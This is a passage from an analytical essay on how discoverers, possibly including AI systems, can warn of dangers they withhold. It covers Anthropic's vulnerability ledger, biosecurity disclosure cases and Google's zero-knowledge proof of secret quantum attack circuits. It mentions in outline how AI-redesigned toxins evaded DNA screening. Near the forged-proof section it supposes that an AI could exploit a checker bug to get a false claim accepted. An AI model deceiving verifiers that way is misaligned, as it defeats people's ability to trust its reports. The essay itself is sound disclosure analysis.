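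In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of such commitments. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives the total at the time as 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 fingerprints, reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and knew of repairs for 629 of them. Each entry starts as a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after it has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and adds the project's name when the disclosure period ends.

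A commitment proves that the sender had a particular document by the time its fingerprint became public. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint first appeared, so outsiders should rely on the day someone outside Anthropic saw the fingerprint. A commitment also can't show that the sender was the first to find a flaw. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* cites a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

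The fingerprint doesn't show that the document is true or that the flaw is serious. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the committed files "could be empty". A zero-knowledge proof can establish more about a hidden document, as Google demonstrated with secret quantum circuits in 2026, but Anthropic relied on trusted reviewers. Six outside security firms examined 6,376 of the model's findings and confirmed 94.2% as real flaws. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88% of the cases compared, but they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 flaws Claude rated critical. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside review.

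A long list of commitments can also mislead. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings. A dishonest sender could commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. The ledger guards against this because Anthropic never removes a fingerprint and marks withdrawn entries instead, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). If the company also opens the remaining entries on time, people can count the hits and misses and judge how far to trust its next warning. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity found ten entries still closed past the 90-day limit. He also complained that Anthropic's policy gave conflicting accounts of when it would publish. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone could check the dates.

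Others may also find the flaws before the ledger reveals them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that researchers reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller public models. Anthropic initially gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the article criticises letting one company decide whose software gets fixed first.

Every flaw in the ledger will be fairly safe to describe once people install the repair, but the chemistry of the tanks will never change. If the AI publishes a fingerprint of a document describing the dangerous procedure but can never safely publish the document itself, nobody will be able to check the fingerprint, and it will add nothing to the AI's track record.

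## Withheld findings in biology, from bird flu to AI-designed toxins

A virus or toxin, like the chemistry of the tanks, is just as dangerous after a disclosure deadline as before it. In four cases since 2011, scientists varied widely in how much of the danger they explained to the public.

| Case | What the public learned | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | The virus could become contagious among mammals | The methods, until an advisory board changed its mind |
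| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | A new toxin seemed to resist treatment | The genetic sequence and, at first, the bacteria |
| Mirror life, 2024 | The whole argument, in 300 pages | No essential part of the argument |
| AI-designed toxins, 2025 | DNA screening had failed, and a repair helped | Data and software, which approved researchers can request |

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend asking how much a piece of information would help people with good intentions and how much it would help people with bad ones, then disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the second group. They argue against treating disclosure as a simple choice between openness and secrecy.

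### Bird flu and the missing middle option

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018. It doesn't spread easily from person to person, so it has not caused a pandemic. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result in a different experiment.

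That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish both teams' conclusions without the experimental details or the mutation data. The science writer Carl Zimmer reproduced the recommendation's wording. The board's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* called the recommendation unprecedented.

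The plan would have kept the detailed methods private, but it came too late to hide the idea. Fouchier had already announced the result, and the controversy made it widely known that two teams had succeeded using different approaches. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire in this way.

Laboratories that monitor wild bird flu also had good reason to want the details, because they could have used the mutation data to recognise a strain that was becoming more dangerous. In a December 2011 statement reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), the US government said it was working on a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need. No such system existed, because American policy since 1985 had been to leave basic research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify the exceptions. Classification would have shut out most foreign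 flu laboratories, including those in countries where the virus was circulating. The Dutch government tried to use export controls, which were also a poor way to get secret information to health workers around the world.

Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that 22 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full. The American board, the NSABB, met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board still saw a risk of misuse, but said that additional information had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation". According to the NIH, the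 US medical research agency, this information included clarifications in the papers, advice from flu specialists, unpublished data about the disease and security information. Journals eventually published both papers in full.

The board acted as a trusted reviewer both times. Outsiders could not see all the evidence behind its reversal, so they had to trust its second verdict as they had its first. The vote on Fouchier's paper also shows that reviewers who have seen the same secret can disagree. Anyone who had consulted just one of the 18 voting members would have had a one-in-three chance of hearing the minority view.

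### A toxin that nobody else could test

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team said no available antitoxin could neutralise the new type. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to withhold the genetic sequence until somebody developed an antitoxin that worked. Fouchier thought the team could have waited to publish, but the journal's deputy editor told Helen Branswell that the discovery was important enough to share with other scientists.

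Other scientists then could not check the discovery. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacteria in 2011 and received them in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a German specialist, asked for the sequence and was told to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel suspected the toxin was a hybrid of known types. He complained that without even part of the sequence, laboratories could not design a test to identify patients poisoned by the toxin. Eric Johnson, an American specialist, wrote to the journal that nobody could critically evaluate the discovery without access to the materials.

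By December 2014 the CDC had found that the toxin was a natural hybrid and that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked against it, according to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that might have lost some of its strength, though she called this a guess.

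The mistake lasted so long because Arnon withheld the toxin when no antitoxin seemed to work against it, which kept other laboratories from discovering that one did. The CDC found the mistake less than a year after it received the bacteria. If it had received them in 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would have found the mistake before the journal published the warning.

An AI could make the same kind of mistake. If it wrongly concluded that tank cleaning can release a lethal gas and showed its reasoning to nobody, nobody could find the error, and plants might pay for a different cleaning method for decades. Showing the reasoning to even one competent laboratory would give that laboratory a chance to correct the error.

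People also wrongly thought that the federal government had approved the secrecy. The journal's editorial said that a government committee had reviewed and approved submitting the papers, and the California department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had neither seen the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything. The California department admitted its error. An AI's developer could likewise exaggerate what an outside reviewer had approved, so the reviewer should publish its own verdict.

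Withholding the sequence from the public was more defensible than withholding the bacteria from the CDC. One of the journal's reviewers thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of immediate release, but wanted the team to publish everything after a year or two. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure in this case, because faster testing would have been valuable and the worst likely outcome was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe.

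Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, suggested two ways to avoid a repeat. A third party with no stake in the research could distribute the data confidentially, or the researchers could agree in advance on when to release it. Only the third party would still be useful if the danger turned out to be permanent.

### Private repair and tiered access

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a requested sequence matches a known toxin or pathogen. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, of Microsoft, began testing whether AI could hide a toxin from this software. They used openly available tools to redesign 72 legally controlled proteins, producing more than 70,000 DNA sequences that looked different but might still code for working toxins.

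They did this entirely on computers. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against demonstrating a threat in a laboratory, because doing so can create further information hazards. Without laboratory tests, though, the warning was less certain. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points out that it is unclear whether the redesigned proteins would still work. Experiments could settle this, but they would also identify the designs most useful to an attacker.

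Horvitz and Wittmann took an early paper to a workshop that autumn. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity at the US National Security Council, told them they probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. They followed a form of coordinated disclosure instead. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team worked discreetly for ten months on a fix, which went to DNA companies around the world.

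One of the first questions from Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, was "Who can we safely tell?" According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team considered anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours worth including. This test is useful for any secret, because telling such people adds little risk and they are often the ones who can help.

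Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports how well the software did:

| | Share of redesigned toxins detected |
|---|---|
| One screening tool before the repair | about 23% |
| Some variants of the toxin ricin before the repair | 0% |
| Average after most vendors upgraded | 72% |
| The most hazardous designs after the upgrades | nearly all |

The improvement was large, but the 23% and 72% figures aren't directly comparable because the first is for one tool and the second is an average. Science News reports that the software still missed about 3% of variants, a figure that probably refers to the most hazardous designs. Some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all, so the repair makes no difference there.

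Horvitz's team then had to explain the work well enough for other scientists to check it. *Science* rejected their first version because it was too vague to reproduce, The Tech reports. The team solved this with tiered access, which gives people different amounts of information depending on who they are and why they need it. The published paper describes the problem and the repair. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and software and considers each request. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and *Science* was, as far as Microsoft knows, the first leading journal to endorse such an arrangement.

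Tiered access fixes the main fault in the botulinum case, because a qualified sceptic can now examine the evidence. But IBBIS is not quite the neutral third party that Keim wanted, because Tessa Alexanian, who works there, also contributed to the project. The organisation may therefore have to decide whether to help people who want to criticise its own work. The permanent endowment, however, reduces the pressure to please Microsoft.

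Horvitz's team also had an easier secret to keep than Dan Kaminsky, who found an internet flaw whose details leaked 13 days after his announcement. Criminals attack computers constantly, but James Diggans, of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. With so few attackers, it was safer to spend months on a repair, but the repair may not have removed much danger. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, worries that attention to software flaws could distract from governments' secret weapons programmes, which presumably wouldn't order from a company that screens its customers.

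Others now want tiered access for AI tools themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published in January 2026 and informed by interviews with more than 20 experts, proposes stricter conditions for riskier tools while trying to keep access fair. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this plan with a similar one for biological data. A follow-up article, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises the problem that checking applicants takes time, and in an epidemic even a few days' delay could do harm. A system for sharing an AI's withheld reasons would need a fast route for emergencies, with likely recipients approved in advance by reviewers.

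### Mirror life, a danger explained in advance

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues) warned against trying. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. According to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse), the accompanying 300-page technical report concluded that the bacteria could spread around the world, kill people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

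The article had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Their warning was more credible because these scientists were opposing their own line of research.

They could risk explaining the danger because nobody could yet create it. They also needed to explain it, since they were asking laboratories and funding bodies in many countries to give up a line of research, and few would have agreed if the 38 scientists had kept their reason secret. Publishing the argument also let specialists challenge any step of it, which Rummel and Johnson had been unable to do with the botulinum toxin.

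The scientists planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025 to examine the findings and discuss what to do. In February 2026, Ireland (2026) was still asking, in *Danger in the mirror*, what people were doing to prevent a disaster. An *MIT Technology Review* article revived the debate that spring, according to ECOticias (2026). Nobody had yet made a living mirror organism, and many experts thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away. Those who signed the warning wanted to set limits before the first breakthrough, while few people had careers or money invested in the technology. A sceptic could reply that these limits would restrict real research because of a harm that nobody can demonstrate. McCarty and Moorhouse accept that the risks are uncertain but think it best not to find out.

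The long lead time makes it safer to publish the explanation now, but nobody can withdraw it later. Ireland notes that the technical report covers both intentional and unintentional routes to disaster. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous as the techniques needed to use it get cheaper. The signers were betting that governments and scientists would agree on controls before anyone could build the bacteria. If they don't, a report that was harmless in 2024 could help an attacker in 2040. An AI deciding whether to explain a distant danger would have to make the same bet, and faster scientific progress would leave less time to agree on controls.

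### When a warning gives someone the idea

The best-known evidence that warnings can attract attackers comes from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, another of the group's leaders, that they had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". The two men started a weapons programme the next month, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Lewis and colleagues cite the programme as a result of American concern about bioterrorism. They also say that Japan took the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful.

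Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, but it doesn't show that al-Qaeda would have been harmless if Western officials had kept quiet. According to Harmouch (2026), the group had long wanted weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden called acquiring them a "religious duty". The warnings may have influenced its choice of weapons more than its desire for them. The warnings also gave the group little practical help. The programme's budget was only $2,000 to $4,000, and the documents describe attempts to get started rather than a working weapon.

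Withholding a finding can also be dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations published their finding that a modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would apply the idea to smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, but they think the case for publishing had to be much stronger here than for the botulinum toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

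Whether a public warning does more good than harm depends on how many accidents it prevents, how many malicious groups it attracts, and how likely those groups are to succeed. As a rough illustration, suppose 20 laboratories each have a 2% chance of accidentally causing a disaster, and a warning would prevent 90% of these accidents. The warning would then prevent 20 × 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.36 disasters on average. If each malicious group it attracts has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, the warning does more good than harm as long as it attracts fewer than 36 groups. If AI tools raise each group's chance of success to 10%, it must attract fewer than four.

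Al-Qaeda's small programme was closer to the 1% case, or below it. As attackers become more capable, senders will have more reason to warn only the laboratories at risk of an accident, just as Horvitz's team first told only people who could help fix the problem. When a public warning is unavoidable, its wording still matters. Concerns about how simple the weapons would be to produce caught Zawahiri's attention. An AI can tell people to avoid a procedure without adding that almost anyone could use it to kill.

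## Google's hidden quantum circuits, 2026

In March 2026, researchers at Google announced that a quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography with far less equipment than previously estimated. They kept the method secret but published a mathematical proof that they had it, which anyone could check without relying on a reviewer or on Google's reputation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way, although mathematicians in the 1500s proved they could solve difficult equations by challenging rivals to duels.

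### How to convince someone without giving the reason

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined zero-knowledge proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who can do only a limited amount of calculation. They exchange messages, and the verifier makes some random choices in secret. The definition suits an AI that knows more than people do, because the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or match its abilities. It only has to trust its own coin tosses. The proof needs three properties:

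- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover will almost certainly convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier, however powerful or dishonest it is.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if it breaks the rules to try to learn more.

Suppose the AI at the chemical plant says that two drums of clear solvent contain different products, though everyone there believes they are the same. It won't say how it can tell. A manager labels the drums A and B and tosses a coin where the AI can't see it. The manager fills an unmarked flask from drum A if the coin lands heads, or from drum B if it lands tails. The AI tests the flask and says which drum it was filled from.

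If the solvents differ, the AI will be right every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, and has one chance in two of surviving each round. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or less than one in a million. The manager learns nothing about how the solvents differ, because the AI's correct answers only repeat coin tosses that the manager already knew. Goldwasser and colleagues built their definition of zero knowledge on this idea: the verifier could have produced an equally convincing record of the conversation without the prover's help.

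Goldwasser and colleagues' example follows the same steps with numbers instead of solvents, and they found a loophole in it. In the solvent version, a dishonest manager could fill the flask from an unlabelled third drum, and the AI's answer would reveal something about that drum's contents. They therefore designed a second procedure that prevents the equivalent trick with numbers. They hoped such proofs could replace a trusted reviewer, so that nobody else would have to learn the secret.

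### What Google announced

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated the resources needed to run Shor's algorithm against secp256k1, the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts. The difficulty of the attack depends mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory that stays reliable because the machine spreads it over hundreds of physical qubits and corrects their errors. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are slow and resource-intensive on a quantum computer, so their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

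Google said it had one design that needed fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that needed fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates used about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits as Google's designs. The earlier design with the fewest qubits used about 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

Babbush and colleagues calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could run either design. The computation would take 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the design. Half of the work depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do it in advance and then break a key about nine minutes after seeing it. The Bitcoin network takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to steal money in transit.

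Nobody has built a machine near this size. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he intended to publish it, as he had published similar ones, but this time he met objections. Gidney thought it unlikely that anyone would build a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years, but put the chance above 10%. If someone did, hardware companies might not replace their cryptography in time, and a published method might help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise between publishing the method and withholding it.

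Saying nothing would also have been risky, because people who overestimated the difficulty of an attack might have put off replacing their cryptography. But Babbush and Neven argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that publishing an estimate without evidence could itself amount to an attack, because cryptocurrencies are worth something only while people have confidence in them. They said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to publish proofs of this kind.

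### What the proof checked

A quantum circuit is a list of elementary operations for a quantum computer to perform. Google's proof covers the circuit for adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the work in the attack. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most quantum circuits of this size. But adding points is ordinary arithmetic, and Google used only operations that an ordinary computer can follow. It could therefore test the circuit without a quantum computer, using a public program that takes the secret circuit and does four things:

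1. It calculates a fingerprint of the circuit, which Google published as a cryptographic commitment.
2. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops if there are more than Google claimed.

Google then used a tool called SP1 to produce a zero-knowledge proof that this program had run to the end on a circuit with the published fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

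The second step does the job of the manager's coin. A published proof cannot toss coins with every reader, so the tests come from the circuit itself. Any change to the circuit also changes the tests, which makes it very hard to design a circuit that passes only the tests it will face. A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1/2¹³⁰

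which is far too small for anyone to succeed by trying again and again.

Smaller errors are easier to hide. Someone can make meaningless changes to a circuit until it happens to draw tests that it passes, as participants in a later public competition did. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) found in *ECDSA.Fail* that 19 of 400 accepted entries consisted mainly of such changes. A circuit that fails once in 1,000 inputs would pass 9,024 tests about once in 8,300 attempts, so a determined cheat could get it through. But Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors, so a circuit that reliable would be nearly as useful to an attacker as a perfect one.

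Readers can get from one addition to the whole attack with a short calculation. Shor's algorithm needs 512 additions for a 256-bit curve. Handling them in groups of 16 leaves 32, and known shortcuts remove another four. Each group also needs some table lookups, which cost 3 × 2¹⁶ gates. Google proved that one addition takes at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates in the design with fewer qubits, so the total is

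28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

The other design uses at most 2.1 million gates per addition and about 64 million in total. Both totals are well below the figures Google announced.

This calculation is not part of the proof. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake in any other part of the attack, and that Google didn't fully explain how errors in 28 additions would combine. A rough estimate suggests that these errors would do little harm. If each addition were wrong for 1% of inputs, the worst the proof allows, the whole attack would fail at most about 28% of the time. The attacker could check the resulting key and start again if it was wrong, so success would take about 1.4 attempts on average.

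The proof also doesn't cover the more alarming figures, half a million physical qubits and nine minutes. They depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale, so readers have to rely on the judgement of Google's engineers, much as they would without a proof.

### How people responded

Some cryptographers paid as much attention to who wrote the paper as to the proof. Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, told a NIST discussion group that he usually doubted claims of attacks whose details were secret, but that this paper had very reputable authors. Another member, Jeffrey Burdges, called the proof "a cute way to generate buzz". Simon also noticed that Google planned to replace its own cryptography by 2029, an earlier deadline than that of any government he knew of. That deadline is modest evidence that Google takes the threat seriously, since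 Google would have to do the work faster to meet it.

Symbolic Software, a company that checks cryptographic software, advised its clients to use post-quantum methods in all new systems, and described this advice as "probably correct". It reasoned that switching too early would waste some money on larger keys and more complicated software, but switching too late could mean permanently losing secrets. The plant managers have to make the same comparison, which doesn't require certainty.

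Symbolic Software considered Google very credible but worried about the precedent and who might use the same approach next. Cryptographers normally publish a claimed attack so that others can refute or improve it, but here others could only confirm the statement Google had chosen to prove. Symbolic Software called for independent teams to reproduce the result.

### The forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to describe a much better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the figures for one point addition:

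| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

No quantum circuit can do this without Toffoli gates or something equally expensive. Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in Google's checking program. One bug let Trail of Bits' circuit perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them. The circuit actually used almost six million. Another bug let the circuit erase a bit, which makes the arithmetic much easier but breaks the rule that the circuit's operations must be reversible.

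The mathematics behind the proof worked as intended. It correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a secret input, but the program also accepted inputs that weren't valid quantum circuits. Google's original software accepted the forgery, and Trail of Bits says that nobody could have distinguished it cryptographically from a proof of a real advance. The forgery's claim of zero gates was suspicious, but a forger could have reported a believable number instead.

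Google fixed the program, and on 15 April Babbush and colleagues released a revised paper with new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits accepted that the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and the people who understand them.

Trail of Bits found the bugs because Google had published the checking program with good instructions. A developer who wants people to believe a secret finding should publish everything except the secret, including the software that checks it. Even then, soundness protects the verifier only from false proofs of the statement the program actually checks. An AI that was better at finding bugs than the people who wrote the program could exploit one to get a false claim accepted, and the proof would hide the input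 that might have exposed it.

### Sixty-three days

On 1 June 2026 Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published complete circuits that did nearly the same job as Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes one with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. They need slightly more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates. The secret had lasted 63 days, according to the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Schrottenloher also published his software so that others could reproduce the result in full.

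Schrottenloher got the main idea from Google. The most demanding step in adding two points is multiplying large numbers while using as little memory as possible. In October 2025, members of the same Google team had explained a new way to save memory in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher adapted it to elliptic curves. Gidney admits that the team knew the earlier paper could give the secret away. He writes that secrets are contagious, because keeping one requires keeping another. The chemical plant's AI could likewise give its secret away by answering harmless questions about other uses of the same solvents.

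Others soon improved on both sets of circuits. In the ECDSA.Fail competition, more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to lower a circuit's score, which was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. Google's best score was about 2.99 billion. The competition started with a simple circuit that scored 10.75 billion, and by 26 July the best score was 1.5 billion. The task was slightly easier than Google's because one of the two points could be known in advance. But Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to the harder task, where it needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, fewer of each than either of Google's circuits.

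Justin Drake, of the Ethereum Foundation, co-wrote both Google's paper, which argued for withholding such circuits, and the report on the competition, which released them. Long and colleagues say they published openly to support reproducible research and help people prepare. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs for the entire attack that needed between 24.9 and 28.2 million Toffoli gates, less than half the lower figure Google announced in March.

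### Whether the circuits were worth hiding

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney wrote, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons against using zero-knowledge proofs to announce such results.

Telling people you have a solution but won't share it attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks the publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. He mentions a public challenge that was being set up as a direct result of Google's paper.

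Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. Bostrom had warned of both effects, but a valid proof makes them stronger, because attackers as well as defenders can then be sure that the warning is not a false alarm.

Gidney's last reason is that a proof identifies someone who knows the secret, so criminals or governments know whom to threaten. This hardly mattered in 2026, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. Gidney says that if such computers existed, it would be "idiotic" to publish a proof that you alone knew a much more efficient attack. An AI developer that proved its model had found something dangerous would likewise tell thieves which model to steal.

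The best reply to Gidney is that defenders got what they needed. To decide how soon to replace elliptic curves, they had to know roughly how large a quantum computer must be to break the curves, and the proof gave them figures they could check. They didn't need the circuits, because post-quantum methods are the remedy however the attack works. For the same reason, Trail of Bits's argument is weaker here, though it is right that people defending software often need the technical details eventually.

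The short time this secret lasted is also poor evidence of how long others would last, because Google had published the main idea five months before it announced the result. A discovery that relied less on earlier papers might stay hidden longer. Gidney, who knows the field well, doubts that this would have made much difference, but one case isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

Keeping the circuits secret for 63 days made almost no difference to attackers or defenders, and even a year of secrecy would have done little. Burdges argued that any serious attacker could hire people to reproduce the result, and an attacker who could afford to build a quantum computer with half a million qubits surely could. Replacing the cryptography will take years, and some of it may never be replaced. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are in an old type of account that exposes the public key, and nobody can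 move them somewhere safer if their owners have lost the private keys.

The same delay could help a great deal with a danger like the one in the chemical tanks. A poisoner would need only the secret, not a rare machine, and the plants might be able to change their cleaning method within two months.

Aaronson first thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had learned over decades to publish, and that frightening people who still used vulnerable systems might be what was needed. This flaw can be repaired, though slowly, and the experts' experience comes mostly from flaws of that kind. It is a weaker guide to dangers that nobody can repair.

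### Claims that no program can check

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption is possible, every statement with an ordinary proof that a computer can check efficiently also has a zero-knowledge proof. An AI could in principle use one to show that it had a proof of a theorem, or an input that makes a certain program reveal its passwords. Babbush and colleagues note that other researchers had already suggested using zero-knowledge proofs for software flaws, but had mostly tried them on flaws that were already public.

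The method needs a program that can examine the secret and decide whether the claim is true. No program can establish from a genetic sequence that a virus will spread among people, because that also depends on lungs, immune systems and crowds. A claim that a government policy will fail is even harder for a program to check, since it depends on what millions of people decide to do. Similarly, the game with the flasks can show that the AI can tell two solvents apart, but not that either produces a lethal gas.

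The AI could prove something weaker, that a public computer model of the tanks predicts a lethal gas when given a secret procedure. This would be useful evidence if the model were good. But the model would have to be public so that people could judge it, and a poisoner could then run it on one procedure after another until it predicted a lethal gas. The participants in ECDSA.Fail improved their attack circuits in a similar way, by testing each new version with a public checking program.

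The model could also be wrong. Trail of Bits found an input that satisfied Google's program but would have been useless on a real quantum computer. An AI searching through millions of cleaning procedures could similarly find one that appears to release gas only because of an error in the model. It might then give an honest warning with a valid proof, and secrecy would keep outside experts from finding the mistake, as with the botulinum toxin.

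## The AI laboratories' cryptography warning of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, the US government and several technology companies urged organisations to replace much of their encryption sooner than planned. Unreleased AI models had helped researchers find weaknesses in everyday encryption, but neither the government nor the companies would say which methods were weak. This is the closest real case to a capable AI warning people of a danger it won't explain, although people at the companies and the NSA, not the models, decided what to reveal.

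### Six days of announcements

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories began private talks with the government in the summer, months before the December warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

On 30 November Anthropic published a much-rumoured result on a different subject, structured lattices, which the new post-quantum standards use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin joked on SMBlog that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

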